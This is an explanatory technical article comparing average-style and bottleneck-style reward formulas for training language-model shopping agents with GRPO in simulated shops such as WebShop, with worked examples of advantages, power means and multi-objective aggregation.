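# Bottleneck and average rewards for training language-model agents on tasks with several requirements

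## Tasks with several requirements and the rewards used to train on them

Average and bottleneck rewards are two ways of scoring an attempt at a task with several requirements. For example, a shopper may want a shoe in a certain colour and size and under a certain price, and a purchase can meet some of these requirements and fail others. Reinforcement learning, a common method for training language models on such tasks, adjusts a model according to a numerical score called the reward. Here it needs one number per attempt, so somebody has to choose a formula for combining the partial results. An average-style reward increases with the share of requirements met, so success on one can make up for failure on another. A bottleneck-style reward stays low if any requirement fails, for instance because the formula multiplies the scores together.

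### An agent in a simulated shop

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to software that carries out the actions it writes. The model receives an observation, such as the text of a web page, and writes an action, such as a search query or the name of a button. The software carries out the action and returns the next observation, and this repeats until the task ends. One complete attempt, from the first observation to the end, is a rollout. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this loop with earlier reinforcement learning on language models, where an episode was one prompt and one response. An agent takes many steps and sees only part of its environment at each step.

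*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a widely used environment of this kind, a simulated online shop built from 1.18 million Amazon products. Crowd workers wrote 12,087 shopping instructions for it, each based on one target product. One instruction is to find black-and-blue sneakers that are good in rainy weather, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars. The agent starts at a search page and types a query, which returns 50 products, ten per page. It can open a product, read the description, go back, search again, choose options such as colour or size, and click "Buy". Buying ends the episode, and only then does the agent receive a reward. Trainers also cap the number of steps, so a rollout can end without a purchase. *VH-GPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training such agents, sets the cap at 15 steps.

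The reward compares the purchase with the instruction. Let $n_{\text{att}}$ and $n_{\text{opt}}$ be the numbers of attributes and options that the instruction asks for, and let $m_{\text{att}}$ and $m_{\text{opt}}$ be how many of them the purchase matches. Let $p$ be 1 if the price is within the instruction's limit and 0 if it is not. In this notation, the formula that Yao and colleagues use is

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{m_{\text{att}} + m_{\text{opt}} + p}{n_{\text{att}} + n_{\text{opt}} + 1}$$

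The fraction is the number of requirements that the purchase meets divided by the total number of requirements. Attributes are properties such as "waterproof". The environment stores each product's attributes but hides them from the agent, which has to infer them from the title and description. Options are settings that the agent must click before buying. The sneaker instruction has four requirements: two attributes ("waterproof" and "soft sole"), one option (the colour) and one price limit. An agent that finds a waterproof, soft-soled sneaker for 80 dollars and buys it in plain black earns 3/4. Any item that meets all four requirements earns 1, even if it is not the worker's target product.

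The factor $r_{\text{type}}$ lowers the reward for buying the wrong kind of product. Yao and colleagues give the example of butter and plant-based meat, which can both be "cruelty-free" and "non-GMO" and come in a pack of two. Without the factor, an agent sent to buy butter could get the full reward for buying the meat. The factor is 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. The formula in the WebShop appendix assigns 0.5 to a product that matches the target on title and both levels of category, and 1 to any product the other cases don't cover, which is probably a mistake. *ShopSimulator* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of shopping agents from Alibaba, reuses the factor and describes it in a way that fits its purpose better. In that version, the factor is 1 if the two products go with the same search query, their category paths share at least two nodes, or more than a fifth of their title keywords overlap.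 Otherwise it is 0.5, falling to 0.1 if the titles have little in common and 0 if they have nothing in common. A mismatch of type can therefore reduce the whole reward to zero, whereas a wrong colour or a price over the limit loses only that requirement's share.

The scoring is somewhat harsh because the formula marks some purchases as failing requirements that they meet. Yao and colleagues re-scored by hand 100 shopping attempts by average crowd workers and 100 by expert ones, giving credit for synonyms that the software had missed, such as "easy carry" for "lightweight". The average workers' score rose only from 74.9 to 76.3 out of 100, but the experts' rose from 81.5 to 89.9.

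### How one number changes the model

Reinforcement learning makes the actions in high-reward rollouts more probable and the actions in low-reward rollouts less probable. What counts as a high reward depends on how well the model usually does on the task. A reward of 0.75 may be excellent on a task that the model usually gets wrong and poor on one that it usually gets right. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict the expected reward, against which the actual reward is compared. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) for mathematical problems. GRPO compares the rewards of several rollouts of the same task instead of using a second model.

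1. The model attempts the same task $G$ times. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers per mathematical question; Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both used eight rollouts per shopping task.
2. The reward formula scores each rollout, giving $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around their mean. The outcome is the rollout's advantage:

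$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

5. Every token that the model wrote in rollout $i$ receives the advantage $A_i$. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one, and it pushes harder the further the advantage is from zero.

Two safeguards limit the size of the change. For each token, GRPO tracks the ratio $\rho$ between the token's probability under the current model and its probability when the model generated the rollout. The quantity that training maximises is the average over all tokens of

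$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

where "clip" holds $\rho$ within the stated range. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the value that Li and colleagues chose, raising a well-rewarded token's probability by more than a fifth brings no further gain. The original algorithm also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Wang and colleagues left that penalty out of their shopping experiments to encourage exploration. The advantage formula itself has stayed in use for agents: *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a paper on models that call tools while solving mathematical problems, has it in the same form.

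Suppose that a model attempts the sneaker order four times, and that every product it buys is of the right type.

| What happens in the rollout | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a shoe that meets all four requirements | 1.00 | +0.375 | +1.00 |
| Buys a suitable shoe in the wrong colour | 0.75 | +0.125 | +0.33 |
| Buys a suitable shoe for 95 dollars | 0.75 | +0.125 | +0.33 |
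| Reaches the step limit without buying | 0.00 | −0.625 | −1.67 |

The mean reward is 2.5/4 = 0.625. The squared differences from the mean add up to 0.5625. Dividing by 4 gives a variance of 0.1406, and its square root, 0.375, is the standard deviation. Dividing each difference from the mean by 0.375 gives the last column.

Both flawed purchases failed the order, but they have a positive advantage because the rollout without a purchase lowered the group's average below their rewards. The update therefore makes them more likely. The purchase in the wrong colour would have a negative advantage in a group with better rollouts. If it earns 0.75 and the other three rollouts earn 1, the mean is 0.9375, the standard deviation is about 0.108, and its advantage is −1.73.

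Every step in a rollout also gets the same advantage. In the group of four, training makes the click on the wrong colour more likely, along with the good search query before it, because both belong to a rollout with an advantage of +0.33. Training separates the two only over many rollouts, because good queries appear in above-average attempts more consistently than wrong clicks do. Zhang and colleagues describe the problem of working out which step in a long sequence led to the reward as largely unsolved.

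If all four rollouts earn the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and GRPO learns nothing from the group. Li and colleagues designed their method for the case in which every attempt fails equally, but the formula gives the same result when every attempt buys a suitable shoe in the wrong colour. Four rewards of 0.75 produce four advantages of zero, so nothing pushes the model towards the right colour. (The standard deviation is then also zero, which is one reason to add a small constant to the denominator, as *AgentMath* (2025), another paper on tool-using models, does.) The overall level of the rewards doesn't matter either. Halving all four rewards in the table also halves the differences and the standard deviation, so every advantage stays the same. A new reward formula can change what GRPO learns from a group only by changing the relative sizes of the differences between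 the rollouts' rewards.

### Completion, coverage and full success

Three measures describe how well an agent handles these tasks. Completion means the agent delivers a final result, here a purchase, whether or not it is right. Coverage is the average share of requirements met. Full success means the agent delivers a result that meets every requirement.

WebShop's formula can give the same average reward to two agents that a customer would find very different. Given a hundred orders like the one for sneakers, the first agent always buys the right type of shoe, waterproof, soft-soled and within budget, but in the wrong colour. Its completion rate is 100%, its coverage is 75% and its full-success rate is 0%. The second agent fills 75 of the orders perfectly and buys nothing on the other 25, so it scores 75% on all three measures. Both agents get an average reward of 0.75, although the first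 never delivers the shoe the customer asked for.

Yao and colleagues evaluate agents on two figures that partly separate such cases. The task score is the average reward times 100, which amounts to coverage adjusted for product type, and the success rate is the share of instructions on which the reward is exactly 1. Even expert human shoppers, who reached a task score of 82.1, had a success rate of only 59.6%, so their average reward was about 0.56 on the orders they did not get fully right. A recent 1.5-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues trained with GRPO also shows a gap, averaging 85.98 on partial credit and 71.62% on exact success. Neither figure measures completion, because an average reward does not show whether the lost points came from flawed purchases or from orders that the agent abandoned. Wang and colleagues report completion separately, as the share of tasks on which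 the agent finally recommends a product, right or wrong.

To explain why models in their experiments did better when training multiplied the scores instead of adding them, they also make two claims about how the choice of reward affects these measures. One is that a bottleneck reward improves the weakest requirement because it concentrates learning on the lowest-scoring dimension. A dimension is a group of requirements of one kind, such as all the attributes or all the options, with its own score between 0 and 1. If this claim is right, the lowest-scoring dimension should gain more under a bottleneck reward than under an average one, and the difference should be larger for that dimension than for those that were already strong.

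The other claim is that a bottleneck reward favours accuracy over completion. Wang and colleagues write that models trained on the additive reward "tend to optimize for coverage or task completion, with less emphasis on accuracy". The difference should show in the share of purchases that are fully right. That share is zero for the agent that always picks the wrong colour and 100% for the agent that buys on only 75 orders, although the second agent completes fewer orders.

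## Ways to combine several scores into one reward

Bottleneck-style and average-style rewards each include several formulas, which are easiest to compare on one purchase. Wang and colleagues illustrate their simulated shop with an order for wide-fitting badminton shoes. The customer specifies four attributes (genuine, cushioned, hard-wearing and unisex), two options (blue and white, and size 40) and a price limit of 550 yuan, for a total of seven requirements.

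Suppose an agent buys a genuine, cushioned, hard-wearing pair in size 40 for 528 yuan, but the shoe is a men's model and comes in black and red. The purchase meets three of the four attributes, one of the two options and the price limit, so its scores on the three dimensions are 0.75, 0.5 and 1. (The simulated shop's software determines matches by comparing texts loosely. If an attribute is missing from the product's list, the software also searches the title and description.) The product is of the right type, so the type factor is 1 and does not affect the result.

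### Eight rules and one purchase

Let $n$ be the number of requirements, $m$ the number that the purchase meets, and $s_1, \dots, s_k$ the scores on the $k$ dimensions.

| Aggregation rule | Formula | Reward for the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Average over requirements | $m/n$ | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| Average over dimensions | $(s_1 + \dots + s_k)/k$ | 0.75 |
| Weighted sum | $w_1 s_1 + \dots + w_k s_k$, with weights that add up to 1 | 0.69 if options weigh 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each |
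| Geometric mean | $(s_1 \cdot s_2 \cdots s_k)^{1/k}$ | 0.72 |
| Minimum | $\min(s_1, \dots, s_k)$ | 0.50 |
| Product | $s_1 \cdot s_2 \cdots s_k$ | 0.375 |
| All-or-nothing | 1 if $m = n$, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Gate on the price | 0 if the price is over the limit, otherwise the reward from another rule | 4/6 = 0.67 if the rest is an average over requirements |

The average over requirements is WebShop's formula without the type factor. With that factor, it is the reward that Wang and colleagues call loose. The average over requirements differs from the average over dimensions only in its weights. The seven requirements are four attributes, two options and the price, so attributes weigh 4/7, options 2/7 and the price 1/7. The price weighs less when the list of attributes is longer. A pair that is too expensive loses 0.14 under this rule and 0.33 under the average over dimensions.

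Setting the weights by hand is difficult. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure as partly blind. An engineer picks weights, trains the agent, looks at its behaviour and adjusts the weights. In the paper's example, doubling the weight on a power station's output doesn't double the output. The engineer also has to guess which trade-offs the user would accept.

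The strict reward in the ShopSimulator paper is the product, with the type factor as a fourth term. In the notation of the WebShop formula, it is

$$R_{\text{strict}} = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{m_{\text{att}}}{n_{\text{att}}} \cdot \frac{m_{\text{opt}}}{n_{\text{opt}}} \cdot p$$

Wang and colleagues also considered an all-or-nothing reward but decided against it, because a model that gets no reward for partial progress has difficulty learning in stages.

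Their product leaves room for partial progress only because it first groups the requirements into dimensions. Multiplying seven separate scores of 1 or 0 would give 0 after a single miss, exactly like the all-or-nothing reward, and so would taking their minimum. With grouping, the cost of a miss depends on the size of the group. Missing one of four attributes multiplies the reward by 0.75 and missing one of two options halves it, but missing the only option reduces it to zero. The sneaker in the wrong colour, which earns 0.75 under the average over requirements, therefore earns nothing under the product, because colour was that order's only option. (If an order names no options at all, the fraction becomes 0/0, and the software has to leave that dimension out or count it as met.)

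With a gate, the other scores count only if one condition is met. The price works this way in the strict reward, because its score is either 1 or 0. If the badminton shoes were priced at 600 yuan, they would fail this gate and the reward would be zero, however well they met the other six requirements. The type factor is a softer gate, since it can also take values between 0 and 1.

Gates resemble the constraints in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014), where any strategy that breaks a constraint ranks below every strategy that keeps them all. A gate doesn't quite achieve this, because it gives 0 both to a pair within budget that meets none of the other requirements and to one over budget that meets all of them. In general, no formula can express a strict order of priority among objectives whose scores vary continuously, as *Optimising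 Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) points out. With seven yes-or-no requirements, however, a weighted sum can rank every purchase within budget above every purchase over it if the price requirement weighs more than the other six together.

### From the average to the minimum

The average over dimensions, the geometric mean and the minimum all belong to one family, the power means. For an exponent $q$, the power mean of the scores is

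$$M_q = \left(\frac{s_1^q + \dots + s_k^q}{k}\right)^{1/q}$$

With $q = 1$ this is the ordinary average. The formula is undefined at $q = 0$, but the result approaches the geometric mean as $q$ approaches 0, and the minimum as $q$ falls towards minus infinity. For the badminton shoes, with scores of 0.75, 0.5 and 1, the reward falls as follows.

| Exponent $q$ | 1 | 0 | −1 | −5 | −20 | −∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
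| Reward | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

The reward falls because a negative exponent turns small scores into large numbers. At $q = -5$, the option score of 0.5 becomes 32, the attribute score of 0.75 becomes 4.2 and the price score stays at 1. The option score, the lowest of the three, accounts for 32 of the total 37.2 and almost entirely determines the result.

A single score of zero makes the whole mean zero at any exponent of 0 or below. Scores of 0, 1 and 1 have a mean of 0.67 at $q = 1$, 0.44 at $q = 1/2$ and 0 at $q = 0$. The geometric mean ($q = 0$) is therefore close to the average for a purchase with moderate flaws, such as the badminton shoes, but like the product, it is zero for a purchase that scores zero on any dimension.

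The product equals the geometric mean raised to the power $k$, so it is not a power mean. It falls below the minimum as soon as two scores are below 1 and none is zero. It also shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. Three scores of 0.9 multiply to 0.73, and ten multiply to 0.35. For a given order, the product and the geometric mean rank all possible purchases the same way but space them differently, and the spacing affects the advantages GRPO computes. Suppose a group has three rollouts: one perfect purchase, the flawed badminton shoes and one rollout without a purchase. Under the geometric mean, the flawed shoes get 0.72 and the group's average is 0.57, so their advantage is positive. Under the product, they get 0.375 against an average of 0.46, so their advantage is negative.

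### How the minimum and the product differ

The minimum depends only on the lowest score, while the product depends on every score. If the black-and-red shoes were unisex, the product would rise from 0.375 to 0.5, but the minimum would not change.

The minimum and the product can rank two purchases in opposite orders. For example, a shoe of a related type (type score 0.5) that meets two of the four attributes, one of the two options and the price has scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so its minimum is 0.5 and its product is 0.125. A proper badminton shoe that meets everything except three of the attributes has scores of 1, 0.25, 1 and 1, so its minimum and product are both 0.25. The shoe with three middling scores therefore ranks above the shoe with one bad score under the minimum, but below it under the product.

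Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains agents to pursue several goals at once, studied this problem well before language-model agents existed. Roijers and colleagues require a rule for combining objectives to be strictly increasing, meaning that improving one objective without harming another always raises the combined score. They find it hard to think of a sensible rule that violates this requirement. Averages with positive weights satisfy it, as does the product when none of the scores is zero, but the plain minimum and the all-or-nothing reward don't.

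Their judgement seems too strong for shopping. If a customer will send back any shoe in the wrong size, a better colour doesn't help, and the all-or-nothing reward accurately describes what the purchase is worth to that customer. It is less convenient as a training signal, because two flawed purchases get the same reward even when one is much closer to the goal.

The Chebyshev function (also spelled Tchebycheff), which Roijers and colleagues use as an example of a nonlinear rule, keeps the emphasis on the weakest objective and is still strictly increasing. It measures how far each score $s_i$ falls short of an ideal value $z_i$, takes the largest shortfall, and adds a small fraction $\epsilon$ of all the shortfalls together:

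$$-\max_i w_i |z_i - s_i| \;-\; \epsilon \sum_i w_i |z_i - s_i|$$

If the ideal values and weights are all 1 and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the badminton shoes have shortfalls of 0.25, 0.5 and 0, so the value is −0.5 − 0.0075 = −0.5075. Adding 1 puts this on the same scale as the other rewards and gives 0.4925. A unisex pair would score 0.495. The function ranks purchases by their weakest dimension and, when $\epsilon$ is small enough, uses the remaining scores only to separate near-ties.

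Welfare economics uses the same two rules to judge how well off a group of people is. Egalitarian welfare is the lowest utility in the group, and Nash welfare is the product of everyone's utilities (or their geometric mean). Leximin refines the egalitarian rule by comparing the lowest values first, then the second lowest if those are equal, and so on. It would rank the unisex pair above the men's pair, even though their lowest scores are equal. Roijers and colleagues mention an application of leximin to cooperation between several agents with conflicting goals. Economists use these rules for fairness, because one person's gain does not compensate another for a loss. The dimensions of a shoe order all concern the same customer, so a bottleneck rule makes sense there because the customer may need all the requirements met at once, not because of fairness.

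As in that research, a weighted sum can fail to rank a balanced choice first whatever the weights. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, a mining company can send its equipment to a place with one mineral, a place with another, or a place with less of both. The owner prefers the third, to satisfy clients with different interests. Suppose the three choices score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). With any weights that add up to 1, the balanced choice earns 0.45 under a weighted sum, and at least one of the other two earns 0.5 or more. The balanced choice earns 0.45 under the minimum and about 0.20 under the product, while the other two earn nothing under either.

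### Separate and joint success

Training aims to raise the expected reward, which is the average over many episodes. When the reward is the average over requirements, its expected value is the average of the rates at which the agent meets each requirement, whether the failures fall in the same episodes or in different ones. The expected all-or-nothing reward is the full-success rate, which depends heavily on how the failures are distributed across episodes.

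Suppose that an agent meets each of five requirements in 90% of its episodes.

| How the failures fall | Expected average over requirements | Full-success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All five always fail together | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Each fails independently of the others | 0.90 | $0.9^5$ = 0.59 |
| No two ever fail in the same episode | 0.90 | 0.50 |

In the last row, each requirement fails in a different tenth of the episodes, so half of all episodes contain a failure. In general, the rate of full success is at most the success rate on the hardest requirement, and at least 1 minus the sum of the failure rates (or zero, if that sum exceeds 1). This range widens with the number of requirements. An agent that meets each of ten requirements 90% of the time could fail exactly one in every episode, so it would never fully succeed but would still average 0.90.

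Failures tend to occur together when they have a common cause, such as an agent giving up before buying anything. When requirements conflict, failures tend to occur separately. For example, an agent that always takes the cheapest shoe meets the price limit but fails the cushioning requirement, while one that always takes the best-cushioned shoe may exceed the price limit.

The difference affects how Wang and colleagues rank existing models. On orders with all the details given at the start and no customer profile, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 had nearly the same average loose reward, at 63.88 and 63.76 points out of 100. However, GPT-5 fully succeeded on 40.78% of the orders, compared with 31.86% for DeepSeek-V3.1. GPT-5 failed fewer orders but lost more points on those it failed, about 61 on average compared with 53 for DeepSeek-V3.1.

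Wang and colleagues also report average scores for each dimension, which help show whether successes coincide. One model they trained with the strict reward averaged 0.94 on category, 0.64 on attributes, 0.38 on options and 0.86 on price. If these scores were independent, the average strict reward would be their product, 0.20. It was 0.35, so high scores on different dimensions tended to occur in the same episodes. Episodes without a purchase explain some of this, assuming they count as zero on every dimension. The model bought nothing on 6% of the orders, which raises the predicted average to 0.24. The rest of the gap must come from high scores coinciding among the purchases it did make.

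The measured average product of 0.35 is also close to the highest value possible. The product of a purchase's scores cannot exceed its option score, so the average product could not have exceeded the average option score, 0.38. When this model got the options right, it evidently got nearly everything else right too, probably because each order in the simulated shop describes one target item and that item's options, so an agent that finds those options has usually found the right item.

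### The minimum within an episode and the minimum of the averages

"Raising the weakest score" can mean raising either of two quantities. The expected minimum is found by taking the lowest score in each episode and averaging those scores over all episodes. The minimum of the expected scores is found by averaging each dimension over all episodes and taking the lowest average. The expected minimum is never higher than the minimum of the expected scores, because the lowest score in an episode is no higher than that episode's score on any given dimension.

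In the example with five requirements, the minimum of the expected scores is 0.90 in all three rows. The expected minimum is 0.90, 0.59 and 0.50, the same as the rate of full success, because each requirement scores either 1 or 0. The two measures are close for the model Wang and colleagues trained. The minimum of its expected scores is 0.38, for options, and its expected minimum must be between 0.35 and 0.38, since the minimum is never below the product when all scores are between 0 and 1.

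In multi-objective reinforcement learning, "scalarising" means turning several numbers into one, and the "return" is the total reward from an episode. The scalarised expected return (SER) averages each objective's return over episodes and then combines the averages. The expected scalarised return (ESR) combines the objectives' returns within each episode and then averages the results. Roijers and colleagues show that the choice can reverse the ranking of two strategies. Their example combines two objectives by multiplying them. One strategy yields (3, 0) or (0, 3) with equal probability, and the other always yields (1, 1). (The original example repeats these rewards over time, which only rescales the results.)

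- If averaging comes first, the risky strategy has expected values of 1.5 and 1.5, which multiply to 2.25. The steady one gets 1 × 1 = 1, so the risky strategy is better.
- If multiplying comes first, every outcome of the risky strategy gives 3 × 0 = 0. The steady strategy still gets 1 and is better.

The minimum reverses the ranking in the same way, with 1.5 against 1 in the first case and 0 against 1 in the second. A weighted sum never reverses it because, as Rodriguez-Soto notes, linear rules give the same result in either order.

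The right order depends on whether good results in one episode can make up for bad ones in another. Hayes and colleagues use the example of a traveller who balances time, cost and comfort either over many journeys or within each one. For a daily commuter, a slow trip today and a fast one tomorrow may average out. But Roijers and colleagues describe a treatment policy that gives one patient strong relief with severe side effects and the next patient neither relief nor side effects. The averages over patients look excellent, but each patient is badly served. Shopping for different customers is similar, because a customer who gets shoes in the wrong colour is not helped if the next customer gets the right colour but over budget.

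A third option is to combine the objectives at every step of an episode and add up the results, which *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes as the default in ordinary reinforcement learning. With a nonlinear rule, this can also change the outcome. In a calculation by Roijers and colleagues, an agent earns (0, 3) at one step and (3, 0) at the next. The total of (3, 3) reaches the ideal value on both objectives, so the Chebyshev function gives it a perfect score of 0. Applied to each step separately, the function gives −1.515 twice, for a total of −3.03. In the simulated shops, the agent's only reward arrives at the purchase, so scoring the final step is the same as scoring the whole episode.

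The loose, strict and all-or-nothing rewards all follow the order that suits separate customers, in which the formula turns each rollout into one number before training averages over rollouts. To raise the minimum of the expected scores instead, a trainer would have to track each dimension's average over many rollouts and give more weight to whichever is lowest. Roijers and colleagues knew of no work on multi-objective problems that used the first order, and Rodriguez-Soto still describes it as much less studied than the other. *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) treats both orders as special cases of a broader approach, in which other measures of risk can replace the expected value.

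## Does a bottleneck reward direct learning to the weakest requirement?

Wang and colleagues ran no experiment to isolate the focus on the weakest dimensions that they ascribe to a bottleneck reward. Their explanation depends on three premises:

1. Repairing the weakest score raises the reward more than repairing a stronger one.
2. The difference survives when GRPO converts rewards into advantages.
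3. Some rollouts meet the weak requirement by chance, because GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that the model has tried.

### How much a repair pays

The partial derivative of a reward with respect to one score measures how fast the reward rises as that score increases slightly and the others stay fixed. The badminton shoes from the previous section scored 0.75 on attributes, 0.5 on options and 1 on price. The derivatives are as follows, where $R$ is the reward and $k$ is the number of dimensions.

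| Aggregation rule | Derivative for score $s_j$ | Attributes | Options | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over dimensions | $1/k$ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Geometric mean | $R/(k s_j)$ | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Product | $R/s_j$, the product of the other scores | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Minimum | 1 for the lowest score, 0 for the others | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average gives every dimension the same derivative. Under the product, a score half as high as another has a derivative twice as large, and under the minimum only the lowest score affects the reward. *C-MORAL* (2026), a paper on designing molecules with language models, also considers a smoothed minimum, $-\frac{1}{c}\log\sum_i e^{-c s_i}$, whose derivatives are positive weights that add up to 1. With $c = 10$, the weights for the shoes are about 0.92 for options, 0.08 for attributes and 0.01 for price.

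The premise therefore holds for very small improvements, but an agent can't raise its option score by a hundredth. Picking the right colour raises the score from 0.5 to 1 in one step. The purchase had two flaws, a wrong colour (an option) and a men's model instead of a unisex one (an attribute). Fixing one of them adds the following.

| Aggregation rule | Gain from the right colour | Gain from a unisex model |
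|---|---|---|
| Average over requirements | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Average over dimensions | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| Product | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Minimum | 0.25 | 0 |

Fixing the colour raises the product three times as much as fixing the unisex model. A factor of 2 comes from grouping the requirements by dimension, because the order has two options and four attributes, so fixing one option raises the option score by 1/2 and fixing one attribute raises the attribute score by 1/4. The average over dimensions has the same factor of 2, so multiplication contributes only the remaining factor of 1.5.

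The loose and strict rewards therefore differ in both grouping and multiplication. Training a model on the average over dimensions would separate the effects of these two differences, but Wang and colleagues trained only on the loose and strict rewards.

Grouping requirements into dimensions can also make the product increase more from progress on a stronger dimension than on the weakest one. If a purchase already meets $m$ requirements in a dimension, meeting one more multiplies the product $R$ by $(m+1)/m$, which adds $R/m$. The gain is therefore largest in the dimension with the fewest requirements met, which may not be the one with the lowest score. Suppose a purchase is within budget and meets two of five attributes (0.4) and one of two options (0.5), so the product is 0.2. Attributes are the weaker dimension, but meeting another attribute raises the product to only 0.3, while meeting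 the missing option raises it to 0.4. The minimum, by contrast, rises from 0.4 to 0.5 with another attribute and does not change with the missing option.

### What remains after GRPO normalises the rewards

GRPO's advantages don't depend on the overall scale of the rewards in a group, so a gain of 0.375 doesn't necessarily produce a larger advantage than one of 0.143. *Shop-R1* (2025), a paper on training models to imitate human shoppers, proves that adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the advantages either. In its example of one success and three failures, the success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure about −0.58, whether a failure earns 0 or −1.

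It follows that in a group with only two distinct rewards, the sizes of the rewards don't matter. Any two numbers can be turned into any other two in the same order by stretching and shifting. If $h$ of the $G$ rollouts earn the higher reward, the advantages are

$$\sqrt{\frac{G-h}{h}} \quad \text{for the higher reward, and} \quad -\sqrt{\frac{h}{G-h}} \quad \text{for the lower.}$$

Suppose three of eight rollouts buy the badminton shoes in the right colour, five buy them in the wrong colour, and the purchases are otherwise identical. Averaging over requirements gives rewards of 0.86 for the right colour and 0.71 for the wrong one, while the product gives 0.75 and 0.375. Under both rules the advantages are +1.29 and −0.77. They would be the same if the rollouts differed in the unisex attribute instead. When a group has only two outcomes like this, every rule that keeps their rewards distinct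 and in the same order gives the same training signal.

*Shop-R1* then states that the choice of penalty doesn't matter as long as it preserves the ranking of the rewards. This is true for two reward levels, but with three or more, the spacing between them also matters. A group of four rollouts in which both flaws vary shows how much.

| Aggregation rule | Both flaws | Only the colour right | Only the unisex model right | No flaws | Effect of colour | Effect of unisex model |
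|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over requirements | −1.41 | 0 | 0 | +1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Average over dimensions | −1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | +1.34 | 1.79 | 0.89 |
| Product | −1.17 | +0.39 | −0.65 | +1.43 | 1.82 | 0.78 |
| Minimum | −0.90 | +0.30 | −0.90 | +1.51 | 1.81 | 0.60 |
| All-or-nothing | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.73 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

The first four columns of numbers are advantages. The "effect of colour" is the average advantage of the two rollouts with the right colour minus that of the two with the wrong one, and the last column does the same for the unisex model. Going from the average over requirements to the product raises the effect of colour from 1.41 to 1.82, but grouping alone already takes it to 1.79. Multiplication mostly shows up as a weaker push towards the unisex model. The all-or-nothing reward, the strictest of the bottleneck rules, has no preference for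 the weaker dimension at all, since either flaw costs everything. (A group with a different mix of outcomes would give other numbers.)

The rules diverge most when they rank two rollouts in opposite orders. A rollout with scores of 1.0 and 0.4 has an average of 0.70 and a product of 0.40, while one with scores of 0.65 and 0.65 has an average of 0.65 and a product of 0.4225. The uneven rollout ranks higher on the average and the balanced one ranks higher on the product. In a group of just these two, the uneven rollout gets an advantage of +1 under the average and −1 under the product, and the balanced one gets the opposite, so the bottleneck reward reverses the direction of learning here. The minimum also creates new ties. It gives the rollout with both flaws the same reward as the one that got the unisex model right, so nothing in that comparison favours the better purchase.

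The size of a reward increase still affects the update if a trainer leaves out the division by the standard deviation. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *GDPO*, an NVIDIA paper on training with several rewards, that Dr. GRPO and DeepSeek-V3.2 do this. A repair that raises the reward by 0.375 then produces a larger update than one that raises it by 0.143. Part of the difference is a larger step for everything the model learns from the group, which a trainer could also get by raising the learning rate.

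### When the model can't find the repair

A large payment has no effect if the model hardly ever makes the repair. A simple model of training shows how the two combine. Suppose a task has $k$ yes-or-no requirements, and the agent meets requirement $j$ with probability $p_j$, independently of the others. Suppose also that training controls each probability through a separate adjustable number on a logistic (S-shaped) curve. A small increase in that number raises the probability at a rate of $p_j(1-p_j)$, which is highest at $p_j = 0.5$ and close to zero near 0 and 1. The expected reward then rises at these rates:

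$$\text{average: } \frac{p_j(1-p_j)}{k} \qquad\qquad \text{product: } p_j(1-p_j)\prod_{i \neq j} p_i$$

If an agent meets one requirement 5% of the time and another 50% of the time, the average reward pushes the weak one at a rate of 0.024 and the stronger one at 0.125. The product also pushes the weak one at 0.024, but pushes the stronger one at only 0.0125. The product therefore focuses learning on the weak requirement, by a ratio of about 2 to 1 instead of 1 to 5, but only by pushing less on the other. GRPO rescales the overall size of these pushes but leaves their ratio largely unchanged. In this model, the product pushes the weak requirement harder than the average does only if the probability that the agent meets all the others together is above $1/k$. A bottleneck reward should therefore suit an agent that is already good at all but one requirement, and be a poor choice for one that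 is bad at several.

In the extreme case, two scores are 0. For example, a pair of badminton shoes that costs 600 yuan and has both options wrong scores 0 on both price and options. Correcting only the price or only the options leaves the product of the scores at 0. The agent gets a reward only if it corrects both in the same rollout, which happens 1% of the time if it manages each independently in 10% of attempts. The average over requirements rises by a seventh for each correction, even if the agent makes only one.

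The minimum can hide progress even when no score is zero, because it depends only on the lowest score. If an agent learns to find all four attributes but still gets one of two options wrong, the reward curve stays flat, and GRPO has no signal to reinforce the better search behaviour.

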